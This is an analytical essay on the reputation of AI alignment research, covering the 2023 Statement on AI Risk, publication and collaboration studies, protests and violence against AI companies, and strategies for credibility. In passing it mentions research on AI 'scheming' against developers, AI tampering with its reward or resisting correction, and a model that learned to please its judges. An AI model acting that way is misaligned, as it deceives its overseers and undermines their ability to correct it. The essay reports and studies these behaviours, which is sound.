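On 30 May 2023 a group of well-known researchers publicly endorsed the claim that had once made Krueger's colleagues stare. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which Krueger had initiated, ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Signatories included the deep learning pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, the reinforcement learning researchers Andrew Barto and David Silver, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

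The Center for AI Safety gave two reasons for the statement. People found it difficult to voice concern about AI's most severe risks, and the organisers wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts shared that concern, so that everyone would know it and know that everyone else knew it. Common knowledge directly remedies pluralistic ignorance, because a professor who worries in private can see that Hinton and Bengio worry too, and knows that the hiring committee has also seen it.

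The statement may have had little misperception to correct, since language researchers in the 2022 survey had, on average, already judged their colleagues' concern about catastrophe accurately. But it could still reduce the professional risk of raising the subject, because a young researcher who mentioned extinction could now point to some of the most respected people in the field.

Signatures are also an imprecise measure of agreement. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement and had second thoughts within days. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) still thought people should worry about catastrophic risks but concluded, "I should also learn not to sign on to group statements." Some signatories had a commercial interest in how people saw AI. Transformer describes how company leaders warn that powerful AI could be catastrophic and then present their own companies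 as the responsible ones to build it. A researcher who already suspects hype may trust the statement less because a chief executive signed it.

The politics were changing at the same time. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* notes that the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI only months before the administration's new research plan called for work on existential risk. The plan came out a week before the statement, so it can't have been a response to it. Extinction was becoming a respectable topic in several places at once, so it is difficult to credit the signatories with the whole change.

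### What counts of papers can show

Publication records don't rely on people's memories, but what they show depends heavily on what researchers count as safety. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers about AI with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align", and found 2,666. They added 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers, then removed papers that were off topic, too narrow or not motivated by a need for safe AI. That left 383 papers, and the number per year had grown since 2016.

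The growth began in the year *Concrete Problems* was published, but it coincided with the spread of deep learning, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh assume is part of the cause. The count can also rise because machine learning as a whole is growing. Suppose a conference publishes 2,000 papers one year, 40 of them on safety, and 6,000 a few years later, 150 of them on safety. The number of safety papers has nearly quadrupled, but their share has risen only from 2% to 2.5%.

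Most of the 383 papers are also only loosely related to alignment as its founders understood it. The largest group deals with problems caused by noisy data and unusual inputs, such as a classifier failing on corrupted images. The smallest covers undesirable behaviour, including AI that tampers with its own reward or resists correction, and contains the few papers on existential risk. Many authors in the largest group may never have thought they were working on the same subject as Yudkowsky, so their papers aren't evidence that they overcame a dislike of that subject.

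Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh draw a different lesson from this variety, arguing that presenting AI safety mainly as a defence against extinction may exclude researchers who care about other dangers and create resistance among those who reject forecasts of extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, likewise regret the tendency to define the field by catastrophic risks from future systems, and defend a definition that covers any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Both arguments are plausible, but the literature review didn't test whether the framing had kept anyone away, because it covered only people who had published.

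### Who writes with whom

Researchers can also look for stigma in who collaborates. Roytburg and Miller examined the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, a neighbouring field concerned with present harms such as discrimination. They used a keyword search and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these 6,442, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both.

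Papers with safety keywords made up about 3.4% of everything at these conferences, even though three of the 12 specialise in ethics, fairness or security. Of the 9,634 people whose papers contained only safety keywords, 87% had a single paper in the collection. Some were newcomers who will write more, but a count of authors includes many people who were only briefly involved.

In the study's best-known result, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. If the same people had chosen partners at random, about 50% would have, since the two sides are of similar size. But some of the separation comes from how the study labels people. An author counts as purely safety only if all their papers are classed as safety, so they can't share a paper with someone who counts as purely ethics, because that paper would have to belong to both categories.

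The collaborations across the divide must therefore involve authors with mixed records, whom Roytburg and Miller apparently assigned to one side or the other. Among people with at least two papers, 51% had used both kinds of keyword. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random. But shuffling also removes the similarity co-authors have simply because they share a paper, so the check can't show how much of the 83.1% reflects a real preference for one's own side.

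The claim that a few people connect the two fields is weaker still. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was 86.4% with shuffled labels, so almost any division of this network would have appeared to depend on a few people. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling, which is a clearer sign of separation.

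Even if the divide is real, it could come from differences in training rather than dislike. Ethics researchers often draw on law and social science, while safety researchers draw on reinforcement learning, and people mostly write papers with colleagues who have similar training. The study also compared the two groups only with each other, so it can't show whether computer vision researchers, for example, avoid alignment.

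The subjects of AI ethics and AI safety research may be growing closer. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers from two conferences with 1,780 safety papers. They converted each title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. Safety papers became more like the average ethics paper over the years, but ethics papers did not move towards safety in the same way. Both fields now study how to interpret models, whether benchmarks are reliable and how people might misuse AI.

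This could mean that alignment is moving towards concerns that more researchers share, which would make the field easier to join. There are also more mundane explanations. Researchers in both fields now write about language models, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike. The sources of the safety papers also changed. The 383 older papers came from the database search that ended in November 2023, and the other 1,397 came from selected safety organisations and individuals, so the results for 2024 and 2025 come entirely from the second group.

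The same study describes four ways the two fields deal with their disagreements: attacking each other, refusing to engage, working side by side without really talking, and looking for shared problems. It warns that open hostility confuses and alienates newcomers. A student who sees prominent researchers accuse each other of bad faith might well choose a less contentious subject, though the study counted papers and did not measure whether students left.

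### Separation from the inside

Engagement can also be low because alignment researchers keep to themselves. Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community forms its ideas through online forums and career advice, AI forecasts, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. Their introduction describes an imaginary student who joins a university club, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and ends up building language models at a company.

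A researcher who meets that student as a colleague could understandably mistake alignment and effective altruism for one group, because the student's friends, career advice and reading may all come from the same circle. The money often does too. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into groups working on the transition to advanced AI since January 2024. The foundation is also Transformer's main funder.

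Much of the community's work appears on LessWrong, a forum that also hosts posts on transhumanism and "techno-eugenics". Krueger wrote there that some claims made on the forum lead established academics to place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know very little but feel very sure. It is hard to tell how much academics are reacting to the forum's associations and how much to weak evidence for its claims. An academic who reads a careless post about how AI must behave learns something about the forum's standards, but may then dismiss a careful experiment posted on the same forum.

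When Krueger asked AI safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish at the usual machine learning venues, they tended to give three reasons: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. None of these is fear of a hostile reception. If alignment researchers don't submit their work, mainstream researchers will rarely review or cite it, and the gap in the publication record will look the same as a boycott.

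The isolation also creates resentment among researchers whose work goes uncited, a grievance unrelated to extinction or effective altruism. Language researchers complained to the publication Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, barely engage with academic venues and so keep reinventing existing methods.

### Four explanations for the rise

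Interest in alignment has clearly grown. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors in AI safety, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. There are four main explanations, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | What we should also see |
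|---|---|
| Alignment became useful | Growth mainly in methods that improve products, even among people who dismiss extinction |
| Evidence of danger grew | More researchers who believe that AI is dangerous |
| Respected people endorsed it | Faster growth after the spring of 2023 |
| The stigma faded | Researchers, including junior ones, who speak openly about extinction |

Usefulness is the explanation that best fits the timing. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could do many tasks but had learned only to continue text, so getting it to do what a user wanted took skill. Alignment researchers had been working on a method that helped. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second scores highly. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained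 this way to those of GPT-3, although the new model was less than a hundredth the size.

Krueger dates the surge of interest to 2020 and credits it mainly to this usefulness. Krueger recalls that within a few years most researchers accepted that there was an alignment problem but denied that it could lead to extinction. Krueger is credible on this point because someone who has spent a decade warning about extinction would presumably rather report that the warnings had worked. Krueger also thinks these popular methods do little to make AI trustworthy. Usefulness explains less well why people study dangers that no current product poses, though companies may want that work done before they release their next product.

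The evidence is mixed on whether researchers have become more worried about AI's dangers. From 2021, and more so in 2022, Krueger noticed professors who were seriously worried about extinction and wanted to know what to do. Yet the typical forecast in AI Impacts' surveys was no more pessimistic in 2023 than in 2016. Worried professors were especially likely to seek out Krueger, who was known for the subject, so Krueger may have overestimated how common they were.

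A small number of converts could still have mattered a great deal. If safety accounts for about 3.4% of papers and another 2% of researchers switched to it, the field would grow by

*2 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 59%,*

assuming that they publish as much as everyone else. A change of mind among one researcher in fifty would hardly affect the typical survey answer. The surveys therefore count against a general rise in alarm, but not against the idea that new evidence of danger brought in many of the people who now work on alignment.

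Respected endorsers can't have started the growth, because it was under way at least two years before Hinton and Bengio signed the statement. They may have sped it up, since academics surveyed about unidentified aerial phenomena said they would be more willing to take part if reputable colleagues were involved, and alignment gained the support of some of the most reputable researchers in machine learning. MATS applications rose during the same period, but ChatGPT was also spreading then and may also explain the rise. The endorsers were themselves reacting to progress in AI, so part of their influence is due to the evidence that persuaded them.

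The best evidence from before 2023 is that stigma persisted but other benefits outweighed it. Krueger remembers that even after alignment had become popular, researchers worried about extinction would drop hints to see how others reacted before saying more. *Unsolved Problems* left extinction out at about the same time. Researchers seem to have acted roughly like the professor in the worked decision at the start, who took up alignment once the chance of good work had doubled, although colleagues' opinions hadn't improved.

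Money was probably one of those benefits. In a 2024 paper about the popularity of mechanistic interpretability, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote, "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." A researcher who joins for these reasons may accept funding from effective altruists without thinking any better of them.

The statement and its famous signatories have probably made extinction easier to discuss since 2023, but nobody has measured by how much. One way to find out would be to look at which alignment topics mainstream researchers are moving into. If the stigma has faded, they should be moving into all of them, including those with no commercial use, such as proofs about how a superintelligent agent would behave. If the stigma remains but the work's usefulness outweighs it, they should be moving mainly into commercially valuable topics and leaving the rest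 to people who came in through AI safety. The publication studies can't settle this because they don't separate those people from researchers who previously worked on something else.

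## AI protest, civil disobedience and violence

Groups that blockade AI companies are much newer than alignment's bad reputation, so they can't explain why researchers kept their distance in the 2010s. But their tactics make them a radical flank in the AI debate, and this kind of flank slightly raised support for moderates in the experiments.

Those experiments combined several kinds of conduct in one description. The radical animal rights group, for example, blocked traffic and sometimes advocated violence, so we can't tell which helped the moderates. In the AI debate, mostly different people have engaged in each kind of conduct. Lawful protest covers marches, pickets and hunger strikes. Civil disobedience means breaking a law openly and peacefully, for example by blocking a door, usually with the expectation of arrest. Violence means hurting people or trying to.

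| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Stop AI chains the doors of OpenAI's headquarters | Civil disobedience |
| September 2025 | Hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Lawful protest |
| November 2025 | OpenAI locks down its San Francisco offices | Alleged threat of violence |
| February 2026 | PauseAI and others march through London | Lawful protest |
| April 2026 | A man throws a firebomb at Sam Altman's home | Violence |
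| August 2026 | Students occupy OpenAI's Washington office | Civil disobedience |
| 19 November 2026 | Crowd demonstrates at Anthropic, and some block the doors | Lawful protest and civil disobedience |
| From 23 November 2026 | Hunger strike outside Anthropic | Lawful protest |

### PauseAI and Stop AI

PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023, wants a pause in the development of the most advanced AI. Its code of conduct bans violence and requires members to obey the law, as the journalist Farahn Morgan (2026) reports for UnHerd.

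PauseAI's largest protest took place in London on 28 February 2026. The group organised it with Pull the Plug, a new campaign for citizens' assemblies with legal power over how companies develop AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates that about 300 people were there at the peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer's account on the website of the climate group Extinction Rebellion UK, reports thousands, but the organisers had no reason to undercount their own march. A PauseAI protest the previous summer drew only a few dozen people.

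Many of the marchers had come to protest about the water that data centres use, AI companies copying artists' work and the power of large technology firms, rather than about extinction. One man with a master's degree in computational intelligence doubted that current models could cause a catastrophe, but still named extinction as his main concern.

Stop AI is smaller than PauseAI and deliberately breaks the law. Two activists who met through PauseAI founded it in 2024 to take direct action, which PauseAI forbids. It demands a permanent international ban on AGI and on AI that surpasses people. Its members have blocked office entrances and chained doors shut, but the group describes non-violent resistance on its website as "the only answer". Only about 20 people attended one of its press conferences in 2026.

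Stop AI's message used to be almost entirely about extinction, with a banner that read "AI Will Kill Us All". In autumn 2025 its members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who thought people shut down when they get too scared. The group now also talks about surveillance, job losses and autonomous weapons. In the experiments, radical tactics helped moderates least when the radicals' agenda was also radical, so a broader message might make Stop AI slightly more helpful to moderates. However, it still wants a permanent ban, which few machine learning researchers would call moderate.

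### Blockades and hunger strikes

On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI padlocked a chain across the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but they refused. In 2026 a jury convicted one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, a 68-year-old former college professor, of four misdemeanours.

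The judge dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of free speech concerns and sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve about half. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* also reports that the AI researcher Stuart Russell testified as an expert witness. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) describes this as the first jail sentence for protesting AI.

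The blockades continued after the conviction. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August 2026 before police removed them. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people demonstrated outside its headquarters. In *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, Pho (2026) reports seeing police handcuff at least four of them for blocking the front doors. Most of the crowd were therefore protesting lawfully, although the headline was about the arrests.

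Hunger strikers have pressured companies without blocking anything. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a founder of Stop AI who had already left the group, sat outside Anthropic for 30 days, taking only vitamins and electrolytes. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, fasted outside Google DeepMind in London for a week, and neither company responded.

Elliot Callender, aged 22, began a new hunger strike outside Anthropic around 23 November 2026 and reached its tenth day on 2 December. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* (Davis, 2026) lists demands that Anthropic give up recursive self-improvement (in which AI systems make themselves more capable), stop developing AI altogether, and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (TechSpot, 2026) reports eight conditions, any one of which would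 end the strike, including a warning that AI might kill everyone.

A hunger strike is hard to place on the scale the experiments used. It harms only the striker, so it should provoke less anger than a blocked road. But it shows extreme conviction, and a researcher who thinks the belief is false may find that more disturbing than a padlocked door.

### The lockdown and the firebomb

The lockdown of OpenAI's offices in November 2025 followed a dispute inside Stop AI. Morgan reports that one of the group's founders stormed out of a planning meeting, apparently frustrated that the group was moving away from its more radical message. He later asked for access to the group's money, and when Hall refused, he hit Hall several times in the head. Hall recalled him saying that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". The founder apologised, but Stop AI expelled him, and he then disappeared.

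Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, written within days, describes a threat that an activist had "purportedly" made. Morgan later wrote that a member of Stop AI called the police as a precaution and said the missing man might be a danger to people at AI companies. Members say they knew of no specific threat. The man was still missing three months later, and Morgan does not report that he harmed anyone at an AI company.

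The attack on Altman's home in April 2026 was much more serious. The suspect faces several charges, including attempted murder, according to summaries that accompany CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. He is accused of travelling from Texas to San Francisco to carry out the attack. His lawyers say he was having a mental health crisis. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but if it's true, the attack is weaker evidence about the movement than a planned campaign would be.

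Violence against AI companies could also come from people with no connection to AI safety. *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), from the extremism research network GNET, describes hostility to technology among some anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists, who want to dismantle industrial society. It also cites a study that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. This association doesn't show that fear causes the support, since people who distrust institutions may be more inclined to both.

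### Condemnations

Both protest groups condemned violence after the lockdown. PauseAI said it had "no affiliation" with the missing man or with Stop AI, and Stop AI reaffirmed its commitment to non-violence. Stop AI had also gone beyond statements by expelling a founder, and one of its members had alerted the police. At a vigil soon afterwards, its members prayed for everyone's safety, including that of people who work at AI companies.

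Some activists thought the rhetoric was partly to blame. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, asked people to stop saying that AGI may kill everyone by 2027. Kaufmyn worried that fear of a coming catastrophe had led to the founder's disappearance. These activists knew the group from the inside, but they were trying to make sense of a painful event and couldn't know what would have happened without the rhetoric.

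Among moderates, Kairos responded to the firebombing with a call to prevent radicalisation. Others had already been keeping their distance. In September 2025 the researcher Anton Leicht warned that a mass movement would expose "reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters".

### Which harms move the public to act

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, which also ran the surveys around the M25 blockade, tested which possible harms of AI make people willing to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder on the forum LessWrong, gives the main results. In a preregistered trial, the researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms, then measured their willingness to act. More than a quarter of the participants later signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the results include actions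 as well as stated intentions.

Human extinction came last:

| Harm | Score on the mobilisation index |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

These figures are index scores, not rates of action, so they don't mean that people who read about the environment were seven times as likely to sign. The order of the versions is probably more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, planned to test eight versions on about 1,600 people in Britain. If the final trial kept the eight versions, about 430 people read each, enough to reliably detect a difference of roughly 0.19 standard deviations between any two.

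Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on harms that were already happening and harms to others they felt responsible for. Extinction is a future harm, and it's hard to be angry with anyone in particular about it.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people, and existential risk again performed worst. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, struggle to imagine exponential change, and respond to stories with somebody to rescue, whereas extinction leaves nobody. Difficulty imagining exponential change should matter less to machine learning researchers, who regularly plot exponential growth in computing power. They also have less need of a story, because they can look at the experiments.

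The post supports its case by comparing the 300 people at the London march with more than 1,800 who signed a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania. That comparison is weak because signing a petition takes far less time than marching. The march was also about much more than extinction, so its size is little evidence of how well the extinction message works.

These results don't measure a radical flank effect, because Social Change Lab varied the harm that people read about, not whether a radical group appeared beside a moderate one. A message can also fail to produce signatures without putting people off. A reader could find the forecast of extinction too remote to act on and still think well of researchers who study how to prevent it. Signing a petition is also different from doing research, and the anger that leads somebody to sign one against AI companies would hardly make a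 professor want to design a better training method.

### Opinion before and after

No survey like those around the M25 blockade appears to have compared the public's or researchers' views of moderate AI safety groups or alignment research before and after these events. The last large published surveys of machine learning researchers predate the lockdown.

Polls about AI's dangers are a poor way to measure attitudes toward the people who work on those dangers. The LessWrong post cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries that found concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. Someone can become less worried about losing control without thinking any worse of the people who work on it, and AI changed in many other ways over those two years.

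Trial dates and stock market debuts are known in advance, unlike the firebomb, so researchers could have surveyed machine learning departments shortly before 19 November and again a week later. To separate the effect of the protest from that of the business news, they could have compared people who heard about the arrests with people who heard only about the share price. The two groups might differ in other ways, but the comparison would have provided some evidence.

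### Whether observers see separate groups

The experiments suggest that moderates gain most when observers can easily tell them apart from the radicals. PauseAI and Stop AI are hard to tell apart because their names are nearly synonyms, both warn of extinction, and one grew out of the other. The groups in the fracking experiment were similarly hard to distinguish, and the moderates there gained little.

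News coverage often treats everyone concerned with AI safety as part of one movement, even when it has no hostile intent. The headline of *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) asks whether "the AI safety movement" is ready for drastic measures. According to the article's summary, most advocates are much less open to such measures than their sense of urgency might suggest, but someone who sees only the headline will not learn that.

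Some AI researchers also have direct links to the protests. *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) reports that AI researchers were among the protesters at Anthropic on the day of its stock market debut. Russell testified at the trial of someone who had blockaded OpenAI. Explaining AI's dangers to a jury is different from approving of a blockade, but it does connect one of alignment's most respected academic supporters with Stop AI. A researcher might take this as a reason to think less of Russell, or to take Stop AI's fears more seriously.

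However, when protesters target AI companies, it is harder to see them and alignment researchers as one group. Anthropic and OpenAI employ many alignment researchers, so protesters who block the doors and shout at staff to resign are opposing those researchers too. This separation is strongest for alignment work inside companies. Protesters don't visibly oppose academics who study alignment at universities in the same way, so colleagues may find it easier to associate those academics with the protesters.

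Contrast may also help a group other than the one seeking the benefit. PauseAI looks law-abiding and patient beside Stop AI. But if researchers already regard PauseAI as radical, making it look less extreme does not help alignment, and may even make the demand for a pause seem like the sensible middle position.

### Dissociation and merging

Moderates have clearly dissociated themselves from violence, which should favour contrast. But PauseAI and many alignment researchers can't honestly reject the belief behind the violence, which is the forecast of extinction. A sceptical colleague may therefore accept their condemnation and still think that the forecast leads people towards violence. The best reply is that thousands of people hold the belief and almost none of them have hurt anyone, though this may not satisfy someone who has just read about an attack.

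Opponents have already treated the factions as one group. A White House adviser, for example, blamed "the doomers" for the firebombing. Officials can also make different kinds of conduct sound alike. In announcing Kaufmyn's conviction, District Attorney Brooke Jenkins praised the jury for rejecting the idea that "protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". One charge was refusing to disperse at a riot, but the conduct described in the announcement was sitting in front of a chained door. Someone who saw only the charges could easily imagine something much closer to the attack on Altman's home.

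Protest has also given alignment new associations. Extinction Rebellion members now mentor Stop AI, and Pull the Plug's co-founder Frieda Lurken also co-founded Extinction Rebellion. Kaufmyn describes her motives as "anti-establishment" and "anti-fascist". A researcher who has no objection to alignment might dislike these politics, while another might prefer them to effective altruism's. PauseAI US wants to stay bipartisan for this reason, but it cannot control what other groups say.

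### Attacks on people researchers know

Participants in the experiments read about attacks on invented strangers. Machine learning is a much smaller world, in which professors' former students and co-authors often work at the companies that protesters target. Suppose that only one researcher in a hundred works at such a company, and that someone knows 100 researchers chosen at random. The chance of knowing at least one person there is

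*1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.*

These numbers are invented, and professional friendships are far from random. Professors at leading departments probably know dozens of people at OpenAI and Anthropic, while other researchers may know none. But many researchers will have had someone to worry about during the lockdown, unlike the participants who read about a fossil fuel company's employees.

Such personal ties could make researchers angrier at the whole movement and less willing to draw distinctions within it. They could also have the opposite effect, since a professor whose former student works on alignment at OpenAI would have worried about that student on the day of the threat and would find it odd to blame the student for it.

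Fear may affect what researchers do in public more than what they work on, since few of the biologists polled about animal research had changed their work because of activists. A machine learning researcher could likewise continue an alignment project but take their name off the laboratory's website or decline to speak at a public event about AI risk. The number of papers would stay the same, but colleagues would be less likely to notice that respected researchers support alignment.

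## Ways for alignment to earn credibility, and what speaks for each

Alignment researchers can choose how to present their work, though they can't control what protesters do or what the press calls them. People in and around the field have proposed four main ways to earn credibility: meet machine learning's usual standards, say openly that AI could kill everyone, stand apart from the radicals as moderates, or widen the field until no single worldview defines it.

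Supporters of these proposals often have different audiences in mind. A professor reviewing a paper wants to know whether the method works, while a legislator may want to know how severe the harm could be and who else is worried. A tactic that persuades one can alienate the other. Campaigners mostly cite evidence from politics.

### Machine learning's own standards

In 2022 Hendrycks and a co-author proposed an approach called Pragmatic AI Safety. They admitted that machine learning's conferences and citation habits were flawed, but noted that the field had still built programs that could beat people at poker and predict how proteins fold. They wanted alignment researchers to copy the habits behind those results by breaking a distant goal into small problems they can test now, measuring progress in ways others can check, and persuading anonymous reviewers. They thought this kind of work would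 be open to many more people than the earlier theoretical research on future AI.

The pilot study of reading material gives this proposal some support, since researchers preferred technical texts by people from their own field. Alignment could also benefit from the outside criticism. In a warning reported by Transformer, a research team compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its developers, with research from 50 years ago on whether apes could learn language, where scientists saw what they hoped to see. The team noted that a small, overlapping group of authors had written most of the papers on scheming and belonged to a close community that already expected very powerful AI soon. Reviewers from outside that community would be more likely to ask for a more ordinary explanation of the same behaviour.

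Peer review is slow, but that is a poor reason to avoid it altogether, because researchers can post a paper online at once and also submit it to a conference. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Another drawback is that overworked reviewers hand papers to ChatGPT, a practice ICML has condemned.

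A more serious objection is that the alignment work machine learning researchers value most may also make AI more powerful. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, develops this objection in *What just happened?* (2026). Ngo uses "pragmatic alignment" to mean a habit of accepting almost any argument that building AI, or helping an AI company, would make the future safer. Ngo explains that this is different from Hendrycks's programme, which has a similar name.

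Much of Ngo's case concerns training models on people's preferences between answers. Alignment researchers at OpenAI developed this method for language models, partly as a first step towards supervising AI systems more capable than people. Some of them also worked on a web-browsing model, on the theory that looking things up would make it more honest. Ngo understands that ChatGPT inherited much of that project's code. Alignment researchers at DeepMind used preference training on a chatbot called Sparrow, which Ngo considers important for the later Gemini models. Anthropic's first paper presented building a general language assistant as a way to study alignment.

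Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI, has argued that it mattered little to ChatGPT's success because training on examples of good conversations would have had much the same effect. Ngo replies that in OpenAI's comparison, people preferred a small model trained with the method to a larger one that had learned from examples. Another researcher pointed out to Ngo that this comparison may overstate the method's benefit, because the small model had learned to please the people judging it.

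The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team gave the best defence in a comment on the essay. Many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, so fixing them will always make the products more valuable. Showing that alignment research sped up AI therefore doesn't show that it did more harm than good. Today's systems could also be much worse. For instance, they could cause a lot of havoc but mostly don't.

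Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but put most of that down to luck. Neither side can settle the point without knowing what would have happened had the research never existed. Ngo does not claim to be certain that faster progress has been bad for the world, and is more confident that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power. This charge about character may damage alignment more among people who already fear AI than among mainstream researchers, most of whom see nothing wrong with making AI more capable. It could still matter to those who suspect that "safety" is a marketing word.

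Pragmatic AI Safety has a rule meant to prevent the problem: researchers should measure whether a safety method also improves general ability, and avoid methods that do. Suppose that, across existing models, each extra point on a test of general ability goes with two extra points on a test of honesty. A method that adds 5 points of ability and 10 of honesty has achieved only what ordinary progress would have. One that adds 1 point of ability and 10 of honesty has gained

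*10 − (2 × 1) = 8 points*

of honesty beyond the usual trend.

However, the rule makes credibility harder to earn. The best explanation for why mainstream researchers took up alignment is that it was useful, and the rule steers people away from the most useful work. Researchers also get little credit for restraint. In another comment, a member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague recalled that in early 2023 the group had ideas for making language models more capable and chose not to write them up. The group then had trouble keeping people and finding money, and the member thought that pursuing the ideas might have made those involved richer and more famous.

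Ngo and the head of the Anthropic team also disagree about whether benchmarks are a good guide to progress. Ngo thinks asking only whether a method works teaches researchers little, and wants them to study puzzling behaviour out of curiosity, as Darwin studied beetles. The team head replies that practical applications help separate real insights from illusory ones, and that people overrate their ability to recognise progress by argument alone. Mainstream researchers would mostly side with the team head. Curiosity-driven work can still earn their respect if it makes predictions that others can check.

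### Saying the extreme view plainly

People who favour bluntness think alignment researchers' caution has helped keep the field disreputable. Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction from AI had been a taboo topic for most of his time in the field. Researchers "feared for their careers if they talked about it", he said, and this set back public discussion by years. If people stay silent because others do, someone has to speak first, and the misconduct studies suggest that a famous professor would risk the least by doing so.

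Nate Soares makes the fullest argument for bluntness in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). Yudkowsky founded MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares believes listeners pick up on shame, so people who sound embarrassed about their fears teach others to dismiss those fears. He adds that a mild request from someone who fears extinction seems "fishy", because anyone who expected everyone to die would surely ask for more.

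Soares's example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, a friend who had helped write it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had been too timid, because national politicians were still talking about regulation as something that would hurt competition and help big companies. He admits that the same events fit both views.

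Soares offers better evidence from the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Before publication, they asked seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one was too busy. People they reached through loose personal connections, including the economist Ben Bernanke, were also mostly enthusiastic. But "most people who work in AI declined to comment", and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately had endorsed it publicly.

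Some people may have declined to comment because they were busy or their employers discouraged endorsements, not because they disagreed. Even so, the blunt message did worst with the audience closest to mainstream machine learning researchers. The people asked also knew they could ignore the request, so anyone the book had annoyed would barely show up in the results.

Holly Elmore argues in *Overton window shift amnesia* that opinion can move quickly and that people then forget it moved. The Overton window is the range of ideas that a society treats as acceptable. When Elmore began organising PauseAI US, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her that extinction was too "weird" for a mass movement. About three years later, the former presidential candidate Mitt Romney called it "our highest and most urgent national priority". Elmore compares this with gay marriage, which few of the adults around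 her supported in 2000. She thinks people forget what they believed and remember themselves as having been a little ahead of their time.

If Elmore is right, a researcher who mocked alignment in 2015 could join it now without much embarrassment. But her examples are voters and politicians, not researchers, and she chose cases where opinion moved her way. Opinion can also move back, and in March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described how talk of extinction had faded after its peak a few years earlier. By September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described that talk returning. AI had advanced enormously in between, so blunt campaigning can't be the only cause of the revival.

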